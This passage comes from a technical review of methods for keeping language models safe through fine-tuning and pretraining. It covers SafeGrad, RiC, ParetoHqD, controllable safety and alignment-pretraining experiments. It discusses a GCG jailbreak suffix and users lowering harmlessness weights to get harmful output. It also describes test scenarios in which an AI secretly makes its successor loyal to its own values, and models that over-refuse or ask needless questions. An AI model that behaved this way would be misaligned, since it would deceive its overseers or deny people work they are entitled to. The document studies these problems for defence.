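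For translation into English, the best correction method scored 3.1 to 4.3 points higher than ordinary SFT. Sampling the languages equally made almost no difference, so unequal amounts of data can't explain the gain. Ordinary SFT lowered Qwen3-8B's score for translation into English from 85.4 to 83.4, while MGDA raised it to 86.7.

Fine-tuning damaged one of the model's existing skills, much as it can damage refusals, and correcting the gradients prevented this. But the test used the same languages as the loss. The experiments also used base models without safety training, so they can't show whether refusals would survive in the same way. Adapting the method to preserve safety would require a separate safety gradient, as in SafeGrad.

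Correcting blocks separately worked about as well as correcting the whole model at once. In tests of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, average scores varied by at most 1.3 points across block sizes, including a single block that covered the whole model. On Qwen3-8B, peak memory was 61.3 GB with blocks and 85.9 GB without, compared with 60.5 GB for ordinary SFT. Training Llama-3-8B took 0.7 to 0.8 hours instead of 0.6.

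These savings would be useful for a safety method that trains all the weights instead of using LoRA. SafeGrad's projection could also work block by block. If the corrected task gradient doesn't oppose the safety gradient in any block, the two gradients can't conflict overall. But this version would remove more of the task gradient. Suppose there are two blocks, where the inner products of the gradients are −2 and 3. The total is 1, so ordinary SafeGrad would change nothing, but the block-by-block version would still correct the first block.

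### From a corrected gradient to a safe model

A safety gradient reflects only the harms covered in its data. Suppose the safety examples cover fraud, with a gradient of $(-1,1)$, but not weapons, which would have a gradient of $(-1,-1)$. SafeGrad's step of $(0.5,2.5)$ lowers the fraud loss, but its inner product with the weapons gradient is −3, so the weapons loss rises. The plain sum, $(2,1)$, has the same inner product with the weapons gradient, so it would raise that loss just as fast.

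Yi and colleagues' tests could easily miss this problem because the harmful examples, safety examples and test requests all came from versions of one dataset, BeaverTails. Gao and colleagues trained on BeaverTails but tested on StrongREJECT, a separate collection of harmful requests, so their results are better evidence that the protection extends beyond the training examples.

The guarantee also holds only for very small steps. If the safety loss is $x^2+y^2$ and the model is at $(1,0)$, a step of 0.1 in the $y$ direction is perpendicular to the gradient but still raises the loss from 1 to 1.01. Many such steps can add up to a large increase in the safety loss unless the safety term pulls the model back.

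Before the first update, SafeGrad's model and its frozen copy are identical, so the KL loss and its gradient are both zero. The first step therefore follows the task gradient without correction, and the KL loss affects the update only after the model has begun to drift. Harmless data could plausibly erode safety this way even when the measured conflict is close to zero.

The optimiser creates a further difficulty. Yi and colleagues, like Hoang and colleagues, used AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, this turns $(0.5,2.5)$ into $(1,1)$, whose inner product with the safety gradient is 0 instead of 2. If the estimates were later 0.5 and 5, the step would be $(1,0.5)$, and the safety loss would rise.

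Adam also averages in gradients from earlier steps, which SafeGrad corrected against older safety gradients. Yi and colleagues show that the gradients have zero similarity after projection, but projection always produces this result, and AdamW changes the step afterwards. Hoang and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover AdamW's rescaling. The low attack success rates remain valid because they were measured with AdamW, but the geometry of the projection can't fully explain them.

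One option is to correct the total weight change after fine-tuning, which accounts for everything the optimiser did. SafeLoRA, which *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* examines, does this after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. It compares the weights of the original base model with those of its safety-trained version to find directions associated with safety. It then projects the fine-tuning update onto those directions, but only where the projected and original updates differ by more than a set threshold. SafeLoRA needs no safety examples or further training.

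But the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version can include other things the model learned, such as how to hold a conversation. The directions that SafeLoRA protects may therefore cover more than safety, and the projection may remove harmless parts of what the model learned from the new task.

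## Can supervised fine-tuning yield an adjustable trade-off?

SafeGrad and NeuronGuard set the balance between a new task and safety during training, so a developer who wants a different balance has to fine-tune again. RLHF on a weighted sum of rewards has the same drawback. Two methods can produce many different balances using only SFT. One puts the desired scores in the prompt, and the other selects a small training set for each balance.

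### Scores in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, extended conditional training from good and bad labels to several numerical scores. Their method, RiC, runs a separate reward model for each objective over every answer in a dataset. It rescales each kind of score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, rounds it to one decimal place and adds it to the prompt. The model then trains on the answers with the ordinary SFT loss,

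$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, r_1,\ldots,r_N, y_{<t}),$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score on objective $i$.

Take an invented request from someone who wants to get into a neighbour's locked shed, with three answers in the data:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for picking the lock | 1.6 | −1.8 |
| A flat refusal | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| Advice on how to ask the neighbour for access | 0.6 | 1.1 |

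All three answers stay in the training data, and keeping the bad ones helps the model learn what the scores mean. It learns to give lock-picking instructions after the scores (1.6, −1.8) and a refusal after (−1.5, 1.4). If a developer later requests a helpfulness of 0.6 and a harmlessness of 1.1, the model should write something like the third answer.

People usually think in weights rather than scores, so RiC has a rule for converting one to the other. With two objectives, any objective with a weight of at least one half gets a request for its maximum score. The other gets a request for

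$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + 2w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}).$$

The scores run from about −4 to 4, so weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness become a request for scores of 4 and 0, respectively. Equal weights become a request for 4 on both. A simpler rule, which turns equal weights into a request for 0 on both, gave worse results.

Few answers in the data score highly on every objective, so RiC adds a second phase. The model writes answers to 20,000 prompts, each with a request for the maximum score on all objectives but one and a random score on the other. The reward models then score these answers. RiC discards any answer that misses the 70th percentile on every objective and fine-tunes the model on the rest, with the actual scores in the prompts.

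Yang and colleagues tested RiC on Llama-2 7B with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,000 prompts and answers. Its front for helpfulness and harmlessness was better than those of weighted-reward RLHF and Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective by reinforcement learning and averages their weights. RiC took 153 GPU-hours with two rounds of the second phase, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for five RLHF models. The first phase alone took 54 GPU-hours and produced a reasonable front.

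RiC had a larger lead in summarising Reddit posts, but part of that lead may come from its starting model. RiC began with the base model, which was still good at writing faithful summaries, whereas the reinforcement-learning methods began with a model whose summaries SFT had made less faithful to the posts.

### Requests that no answer satisfies

An ideal model trained in this way would answer a request for scores $s$ with probability

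$$p(y\mid x,s) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y)=s]}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y')=s]},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the answer's scores match the request and 0 otherwise. If no answer has the requested scores, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. A real model still writes something, but what it writes depends on how it generalises from other scores.

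This happens routinely with RiC's conversion rule. Equal weights request a score of 4 on both rewards, which only about one answer in a billion would get if the two scores were independent and normally distributed. The method relies on the model learning that higher numbers go with better answers. In tests with a single reward, requesting higher scores did produce higher scores. But Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, point out that nothing guarantees this kind of generalisation. Yang and colleagues also found that RiC did not work well when two rewards were positively correlated. The results formed no clear front, possibly because the model followed one score and ignored the other.

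Harmful requests are likely to be especially difficult. Many of the best-scoring examples probably come from requests where helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict, such as a request for a bread recipe. No answer to a request for bomb-making instructions can get the maximum score on both, and the bread recipe examples don't show which score to give up.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user wants to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents to get. With all the weight on harmlessness, it asked what a fake identity was. With equal weights, it ignored the deception and gave ordinary advice about job applications. This answer was less harmful than the first, but it was hardly a considered response.

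### Selecting the training data

In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a separate model for each set of weights, using only about a hundred well-chosen answers. They put no scores in the prompt.

Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted 0.8 and 0.2. ParetoHqD's preference direction is then the line from the ideal point (1, 1) through (0.8, 0.2). Everywhere on this line, harmlessness is four times as far below its maximum as helpfulness is.

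A weighted sum specifies the balance less precisely. Answers at (0.8, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.8) both have a weighted sum of 0.72, though the second is far safer. ParetoHqD would select the first over the second because only the first is close to the line. With two objectives, the weighted shortfalls $w_1(1-r_1)$ and $w_2(1-r_2)$ are equal at every point on the line. Minimax scalarization targets the same balance, which helps explain why the lines can reach concave parts of a front. Gu and colleagues confirmed this on a subset of HH-RLHF constructed to have a concave region. Selecting the 100 answers with the highest weighted sum never picked any from that region, regardless of the weights.

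The line also passes through poor answers, so ParetoHqD first narrows the data to good ones. It selects every answer that no other answer dominates, then does the same among the remaining answers, and repeats this until it has at least 550 for 11 sets of weights. In the first fine-tuning stage, each model trains on the 100 selected answers nearest its line. This stage runs for 200 steps of eight examples each, or 16 passes over the same answers, which risks overfitting.

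In the second stage, three of the models generate new training data by answering 10,000 prompts. These are the model closest to full weight on each objective and the one closest to equal weights. ParetoHqD filters the answers in the same way, then trains every model on the 50 answers nearest its line from the most suitable of the three models.

This filter compares answers to different prompts, so a good reply to an easy question can displace a careful reply to a dangerous one. The selected data may then contain few examples of handling a real conflict between objectives well.

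### Hypervolume and cost

Gu and colleagues compare whole fronts by hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a chosen reference point that is worse than every model on both scores. For example, if the reference point is (0, 0) and two models score (0.9, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.8), the rectangles from the reference point to each model have areas of 0.27 and 0.40. They overlap by $0.5\times0.3=0.15$, so the hypervolume is $0.27+0.40-0.15=0.52$. A larger value means the models score higher, cover a wider range of trade-offs, or both.

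Gu and colleagues tested ParetoHqD on Yang and colleagues' two tasks, again with Llama-2 7B, and reported that it had the best Pareto front on both. The table gives their results for helpfulness and harmlessness. MOD, from Shi and colleagues, trains one model per objective and combines the models' predictions during generation. An answer counts as collapsed if it repeats a phrase more than three times or has fewer than five words.

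| Method | Sets of weights | Hypervolume | GPU-hours | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-reward RLHF | 5 | 0.38 | 2,273 | 35% |
| Rewarded Soups | 11 | 0.36 | 924 | 31% |
| MOD | 11 | 0.35 | 924 | 50% |
| MODPO | 5 | 0.51 | 514 | 14% |
| RiC | 11 | 0.63 | 132 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 11 | 0.75 | 56 | 7% |

The comparison puts RLHF and MODPO at a disadvantage, because testing more weights can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. In the example above, adding a third model at (0.7, 0.6) would raise the hypervolume from 0.52 to 0.58 without any change to the first two.

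A more serious problem is that ParetoHqD uses the same reward models to select its training data and to score its results. These models also seem to penalize broken text only lightly, since RiC had the second-best hypervolume even though 42% of its answers had collapsed. A high hypervolume here is therefore weak evidence that people would find the answers useful.

In an ablation by Gu and colleagues, SFT on the full dataset produced 36% collapsed answers. Training on only the 100 answers with the highest weighted sum cut this to 6.7%, and using preference directions instead cut it to 6.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from using a small set of high-scoring answers. This supports a simpler explanation than the one Gu and colleagues give, which attributes the collapse to training on weighted sums because they can mix answers with conflicting patterns. The directions mattered more for the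 range of trade-offs that the models covered.

### One model or many

| | RiC | ParetoHqD |
|---|---|---|
| Models stored | One | One for each set of weights |
| Weights not used in training | Change the scores in the prompt | Fine-tune another model |
| Scores that no training answer has | The model extrapolates | Training uses the nearest real answers |

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that storing so many models is a limitation. It could be a minor one, because both teams used LoRA. At their setting, the added matrices are at most about 3% of the size of the originals, so a developer could store one copy of the base model and a small add-on for each set of weights.

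ParetoHqD takes about 0.8 GPU-hours for each new set of weights, based on the published compute figures for its two stages. Its total compute would match RiC's after roughly 90 more sets. ParetoHqD therefore takes less compute to train for a company with a few kinds of customer, while RiC is more practical if each user gets a personal setting.

RiC's control is uneven. Once an objective has half the weight, raising that weight further lowers the score requested for the other objective without changing its own. In Gu and colleagues' summarisation test, RiC's models clustered on part of the front. ParetoHqD never requests an impossible score, but if no good answers lie near a line, the model trains on answers with a different balance from the one intended, and the developer would have to test it to find out.

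### Turning harmlessness down

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) argue for adjustable safety in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. Game developers need violent dialogue that a standard model may refuse to write, and people who run harassment training need to discuss discriminatory language. Norms also differ between countries, for instance on alcohol. Training a new model for each group would be too expensive.

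An adjustable harmlessness weight is dangerous because users can also lower it. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful scores. They say all conditional training methods share this problem, and they call for more checks and filters. With no weight on harmlessness, ParetoHqD's answers were helpful but sometimes potentially harmful. Shi and colleagues found that MOD also accepts negative weights. Moving the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4 lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9, while helpfulness barely changed. Their models had been trained only to be safer or more helpful, so a developer can create a control for harm without deliberately training a model to be harmful.

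How much this matters depends on who can set the trade-off. A company that runs the model on its own servers can write RiC's scores into the prompt and remove any that a user types. With ParetoHqD, it can decline to offer the models that put little weight on harmlessness. Neither precaution works if the model's weights are public, because anyone can give a RiC model whatever scores they like, and anyone with a hundred suitable answers and about half a GPU-hour could repeat ParetoHqD's first stage.

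Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the control with the provider. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at the customer's company, writes a description of what the model may produce. The provider reviews the description, edits it if necessary, and gives the customer an interface with it built in. End users never have direct access to the adjustable model.

A written description can also be much more precise than a weight. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the description for a games company allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. A lower harmlessness weight can't express that distinction, and would probably make the model less careful about poisons as well as fiction.

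Ordinary SFT may not be enough to make a model follow such descriptions. Zhang and colleagues took a model that had undergone SFT but not preference tuning, and gave it the rules of a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, along with five example answers. It still wrote a story about a bar serving beer and wine. Their method uses preference tuning. The test doesn't show what SFT on many such descriptions would achieve.

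They also score safety and helpfulness together. Each answer gets a helpfulness score from 0 to 1, which is added to the total if the answer follows the description and subtracted if it doesn't. A refusal adds nothing, and a helpful but forbidden answer lowers the total. This would be a useful test for RiC and ParetoHqD, whose published results don't separate attack success from over-refusal.

A fixed lower bound on harmlessness would leave some room for adjustment while ruling out the most dangerous settings. Constrained methods such as MOPO build thresholds into training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MOPO's safety thresholds as tunable, so the developer, rather than the user, must still choose them.

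RiC has no such bound, but a provider could add one by raising any harmlessness request below a minimum to that minimum. For example, a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness normally becomes a request for a score of −2.4, but with a minimum of 1 the model would receive a request for 1 instead. The answer could still score below the minimum, particularly for prompts unlike those in the training data.

A single minimum harmlessness score would also restrict the games company as much as someone asking about weapons. Scoring harmlessness separately for offensive language and dangerous assistance would let the provider fix a high minimum for dangerous assistance and leave the score for offensive language adjustable. RiC can handle three objectives, but Yang and colleagues' third was humour, and they didn't test a minimum. If the two kinds of harmlessness were strongly correlated in the training data,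 the model might also fail to tell them apart, as it did with other correlated rewards.

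## Should objectives be trained in sequence or together?

Most pipelines train objectives one after another, usually starting with next-token prediction, then refusals, then a customer's own task. A developer could instead train on the sum of all the objectives' losses throughout, or start safety training earlier and continue it alongside the other objectives.

### How a later stage can undo an earlier one

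A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to show the problem. Let the safety loss be $x^2$ and the task loss $(x+y-2)^2$. The two objectives are compatible because both losses are zero at $x=0$, $y=2$.

Training starts at $(0,0)$, where the safety loss is already zero, so training on safety first changes nothing. Training on the task alone then raises both weights together, because their gradients are the same, until they stop at $(1,1)$. The task loss is zero there, but the safety loss has risen to 1. In the opposite order, task training again ends at $(1,1)$, and safety training then returns $x$ to 0 without moving $y$.

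| Training | Final weights | Safety loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, then task | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Task, then safety | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

Training in sequence favors the last objective at the expense of the earlier one, even though both could have been met. Stopping the last stage early doesn't fix this. Halfway through that stage, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the safety loss is 0.25 and the task loss is 1, both higher than when the two objectives are trained together.

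Fine-tuning on school mathematics may damage refusals in a similar way. If the objectives conflict, joint training can't satisfy both, but it can avoid unnecessary losses.

### When should safety training begin?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested timing within pretraining. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, introducing the rewritten pages, refusal dialogues and harmfulness tags from Maini and colleagues after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. A second set of runs left out the tags.

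Until the interventions began, the models trained only on text rated safe. The "never" model was therefore trained on filtered text rather than ordinary web text, so we can't use the experiment to compare any of the schedules with training without filtering or interventions.

Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems. Sam and colleagues plot the attack success rates at each stage but don't list the values, so the table gives the ranking of start times and the highest mark on each chart's scale. Ordinary sampling here means drawing each token from the ten most probable. SafeBeam is the search method that discards partial answers likely to be followed by a harmfulness tag.

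| Stage | Top of the scale | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 35% | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 6% | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | 60% | about 20% | 0% |

Instruction tuning reduced attack success to single digits under every schedule. The clearest differences appeared only after the mathematics training, much as in the earlier study by Maini and colleagues. With ordinary sampling, the model trained without the interventions was the least safe immediately after pretraining.

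The team also attacked the models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the answer begin with "Sure". Models whose interventions began at 20% or 60% resisted this significantly better than the "never" model, and also better than the model whose interventions began at 0%. Overall, the paper recommends starting early, but this result and the ones for ordinary sampling fit a weaker recommendation to start well before the end.

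The best time to introduce tags in training depends on how the model's answers are decoded. Ordinary sampling is safe if the model gives harmful text little probability, but SafeBeam needs a good estimate of whether the text so far is harmful. Suppose a model trained with tags from the start gives a harmful continuation a probability of 12%, and a model trained with tags from a later point gives it 8%. The second is safer under ordinary sampling. But suppose the first model predicts a tag with 4% probability after harmful text and 0.2% after harmless text, while the second predicts one with 1% and 0.8%. SafeBeam can then easily pick out the first model's harmful continuations but will often miss the second's.

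These numbers are invented, but an earlier start does give a model more practice at predicting tags. It also exposes the model to more of the harmful text that carries them, which might be why starting at 0% isn't best for ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues instead suggest that safety training lasts better if the model has first absorbed general, safe text. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

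Sam and colleagues' comparison of start times also doesn't separate timing from quantity. If interventions make up a constant share of the text once they begin, starting 20% of the way through pretraining supplies 80% as much intervention data as starting at the beginning, and starting at 60% supplies 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for this. The earliest start may therefore have done best with SafeBeam because it supplied more tagged text. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of feedback throughout pretraining with feedback near the end has the same weakness.

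Some models with less intervention data were safer, which quantity can't explain but chance might. The error bars cover five rounds of sampling from each model, not repeated pretraining, and each pretraining run took about 5,000 H100 GPU-hours. A cleaner test would give every model the same intervention tokens and change only their position. It would also include a schedule that stops the interventions partway, since all three schedules here continued them to the end of pretraining.

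Adding safety data reduced capability slightly or not at all. Average scores were 37.2% when the safety data started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% when it was never added. The tests included science questions, common sense, factual recall and mathematics. I would not read much into the low score for 60%, since there were no repeated runs, but I see no sign here that safety data from the outset makes a model less capable.

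Earlier interventions slightly increased the share of harmless requests that the model answered with ordinary sampling, but slightly increased refusals with SafeBeam. The answers that the model still gave with SafeBeam were more helpful. The requests came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4o-mini classified the responses as helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals or full refusals. Few Alpaca requests look dangerous, so this is an easy test of over-refusal.

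Finally, the team trained simple classifiers to tell safe from unsafe web pages using the models' internal activations. Earlier interventions made the two easier to separate, especially with tags. The effect is modest. For models fresh from pretraining, the chart spans only 0.785 to 0.815 for the chance that the classifier ranks a random unsafe page above a random safe one. We should also expect tags to help somewhat, because predicting a tag is already a form of classifying text as unsafe.

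### Large datasets and small ones

Training on everything together can also fail, because a large dataset can outweigh a small one. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens in DPO, which usually sums the loss over the preference pairs from all the datasets.

If a model is trained on the summed loss of 60,000 helpfulness pairs and 3,000 safety pairs, an update that lowers the average helpfulness loss by 0.01 and raises the average safety loss by 0.1 changes the total by $-600+300=-300$. The total loss falls even though safety worsens by ten times as much as helpfulness improves. Dividing each dataset's loss by its size makes the change $-0.01+0.1=0.09$, so the same update now raises the total. But each safety pair then counts as much as 20 helpfulness pairs, which makes the model more likely to memorise the safety pairs. Corrado and colleagues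 add that equal weights can lead to too much training on easy tasks at the expense of hard ones.

Their method, AutoMixAlign, first trains a specialist model on each dataset and records its loss on every example. It then trains one generalist to catch up with all the specialists:

$$\min_\theta \max_i \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{z\in D_i}\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\},$$

where $D_i$ is the dataset for task $i$, $z$ is an example and $\theta_i$ are the specialist's weights. This is minimax scalarization with the specialists' losses as reference values, and it resembles DoReMi's use of a reference model in pretraining.

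Suppose the generalist's losses on two safety examples are 0.3 and 0.9, and the safety specialist's are 0.5 and 0.4. The generalist's shortfall is 0 on the first example, where it is ahead, and 0.5 on the second, so its average shortfall is 0.25. Without the cut-off at zero, its lead on the first example would partly offset its shortfall on the second, and the average would be 0.15. If the shortfall on helpfulness is 0.1, training shifts towards safety.

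One version of the method changes the weights on the losses. The other changes how often each dataset is sampled, which avoids computing gradients that would then be given almost no weight. The sampling version also reserves a small share of samples for every dataset. Otherwise, a neglected task might not be sampled at all, and there would be no examples to show that it had fallen behind.

In tests on combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and coding, Corrado and colleagues report average scores up to 9.42% higher than those of standard DPO, and better results than averaging the specialists' weights. They tested harmlessness with ToxiGen, so that result concerns toxic language rather than dangerous requests. The method also assumes that one model can usually match every specialist. This is plausible for coding and safety, but less so when a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist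 give opposite answers to the same prompt, because minimax can then only divide the loss in performance between the two objectives.

### What later stages need from earlier ones

Some objectives can't be trained together from the start because one depends on another. For instance, reinforcement learning does little to strengthen a behaviour that the model almost never shows.

An early version of Reflection AI's Beam rarely admitted that it did not know an answer. The developers therefore fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were admissions of ignorance and one-third correct answers, before applying reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above one half.

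They also give an equation for how common a behaviour becomes during reinforcement learning. If $q$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, q(1-q),$$

where $g$ is how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant fitted on a single training run. At $q=1\%$ the factor $q(1-q)$ is about 0.01, and at 50% it is 0.25. A common behaviour therefore gains ground about 25 times faster than a rare one with the same advantage in reward.

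The equation also predicts that a safety habit such as refusing, once learned in SFT, should stay as common as it was if refusing doesn't affect the reward, and should become less common if refusing lowers it. This prediction is an application of the equation, not a reported test. A related equation for the reward itself predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best the model could do in several attempts. These figures are averages over one developer's pipeline.

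Combining many objectives in one reinforcement-learning run also caused problems. Some of Beam's tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began asking needless questions in unrelated conversations. Reflection AI reduced this by adding one penalty for padding, including unnecessary questions, and another for withholding content, including unwarranted refusals.

### Keeping the pretraining loss

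A developer who trains in sequence can still carry an earlier loss into a later stage. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early model tuned with RLHF, by adding gradients from pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning updates. This amounts to adding one term to the usual RLHF objective,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets its weight.

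RLHF's drift penalty applies only to the prompts used for tuning. If those are all English conversations, the penalty does little to protect the model's French or its ability to continue a proof. The pretraining term covers whatever text the developer includes. In the two-weight example, keeping any positive weight on the first loss during the second stage leads to $(0,2)$, where both losses are zero. When objectives conflict, the result depends on the size of $\gamma$, so the developer again has to choose the weights in a weighted sum.

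This approach preserves what the model learned from its pretraining text, good or bad. Ordinary web text would preserve general ability but also some of the tendencies that preference tuning is meant to suppress. Text with rewritten pages and refusal dialogues might preserve safety as well. Sam and colleagues didn't test this, since their mathematics fine-tuning used no safety data.

### Two teachers and one student

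Reflection AI trained Beam's two main groups of objectives separately, which avoided choosing an order for them. It trained an agentic expert for coding, reasoning and tool use, and an alignment expert for safety, helpfulness and conversation. It then combined the two by distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions.

The student started from the midtrained model and had SFT on both experts' data, along with answers that the experts had written. This alone didn't recover the performance of both. In the next phase, each step used 512 tasks, and the student wrote eight answers to each. For every answer the system picked one teacher, and the loss at each token was

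$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{teacher}}\big),$$

computed over the whole vocabulary. There was no other reward. Because the student wrote the answers itself, it received corrections in the situations that its own mistakes led to.

The type of task determined which expert was the teacher. The agentic expert supervised all the mathematics, coding and search tasks, and the alignment expert supervised all the safety and conversation tasks. The two experts split instruction following and long documents evenly. For some tasks with tools, the agentic expert had a 60% chance of being chosen and the alignment expert had a 40% chance.

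Splitting a task in this way doesn't make the student average its teachers' predictions. For a fixed context, the distribution that minimises the expected loss is

$$p_{\text{student}} \propto p_{\text{agentic}}^{\,0.6}\; p_{\text{alignment}}^{\,0.4}.$$

Suppose the agentic expert gives a harmful next step a probability of 50% and the alignment expert gives it 0.01%. A weighted average would be 30%, but this formula gives about 2.5%. A very low probability from either expert nearly rules out a step. That is useful for safety, though an overcautious expert could also rule out harmless steps.

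The table shows some of the published comparisons between the student and its teachers. Dashes mark tasks that a teacher did not supervise.

| Test | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
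| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and abstention) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student beat the higher available teacher score on 11 of the 15 tests and fell short on the other four by at most 3.2 points, so combining the experts sacrificed little capability. However, the alignment teacher's coding scores are missing, so it is impossible to tell how much coding ability that teacher had lost, and therefore how large a conflict the distillation resolved.

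The 15 tests don't cover safety, which Reflection AI analyse separately. They report that the finished Beam model refused or redirected harmful requests at the highest rate of any open-weight model on the Pareto front between doing so and answering harmless requests. Beam differs from the other models in almost every respect, so this comparison can't show what the two teachers contributed. A comparison with a single model trained on both sets of rewards, together or in sequence, would be more informative, but the merging experiments compare distillation only with SFT.

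Distillation also doesn't change the existing balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the alignment expert supervised the safety tasks, so the student inherited that expert's balance. Safety data made up 1.6% of the examples and 0.2% of the tokens in the expert's SFT data. Other training data can easily outweigh such a small share, although targeted reinforcement learning followed.

Assigning teachers by task also risks what Reflection AI call "split-braining", where the student behaves like one expert or the other depending on what the prompt looks like. They tested for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations, and performance didn't drop significantly. But while building the test, they found that models sometimes didn't respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment expert.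 Split-braining could also affect safety if a harmful request were presented as a routine coding task, but the test, as described, measured reasoning, not refusals.

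## Do the safety effects of early training survive later training?

When objectives are trained in sequence, the last stage has the advantage, so safety built into pretraining or midtraining has to last through all later training. What has to last depends on the method. Filtering leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, which later training must not fill. Rewritten pages and example refusals create a tendency, meaning a response the model usually gives unless something pushes it towards another. Some recent work aims for a motive, which here means the rule that best predicts the model's choices when two rules would lead to different ones, for instance when following a procedure has more drawbacks than ignoring it.

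Most attempts to create tendencies and motives early in training use synthetic documents. Alignment midtraining further trains a base model on invented articles, memos and stories that describe how an AI behaves and why. The documents look like ordinary pretraining text, and the model learns to hold conversations only after this training.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on it might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant, then produce it when prompted to act as one. *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For two of the models, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents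 and well in the other's.

The misalignment score comes from 4,174 invented scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model selects the bad action, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question. The model only selects a written option for an "AI assistant". It does not have to carry out a deception, and most of these models probably couldn't do so.

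Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect generalises.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
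|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text + badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text + well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text may reflect guessing rather than a leaning towards misalignment. Guessing can't explain the 9%. The fall to 6% on the textbook questions also shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

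Every model then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on stories of good AIs made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the gap therefore survived about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. But the post-training safety data mainly covered toxic language and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, so the later stages neither taught the tested behaviour directly nor opposed it.

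The documents about badly behaved AIs had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The paper suggests that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it, as Li and colleagues argued about 4chan text. If so, early training can still influence a model's representations after its effect on behaviour has reversed.

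The documents also worked when they were added only near the end of base-model training. Models given 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1% scored 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as many tokens were spread throughout. A developer could therefore revise the documents without repeating pretraining.

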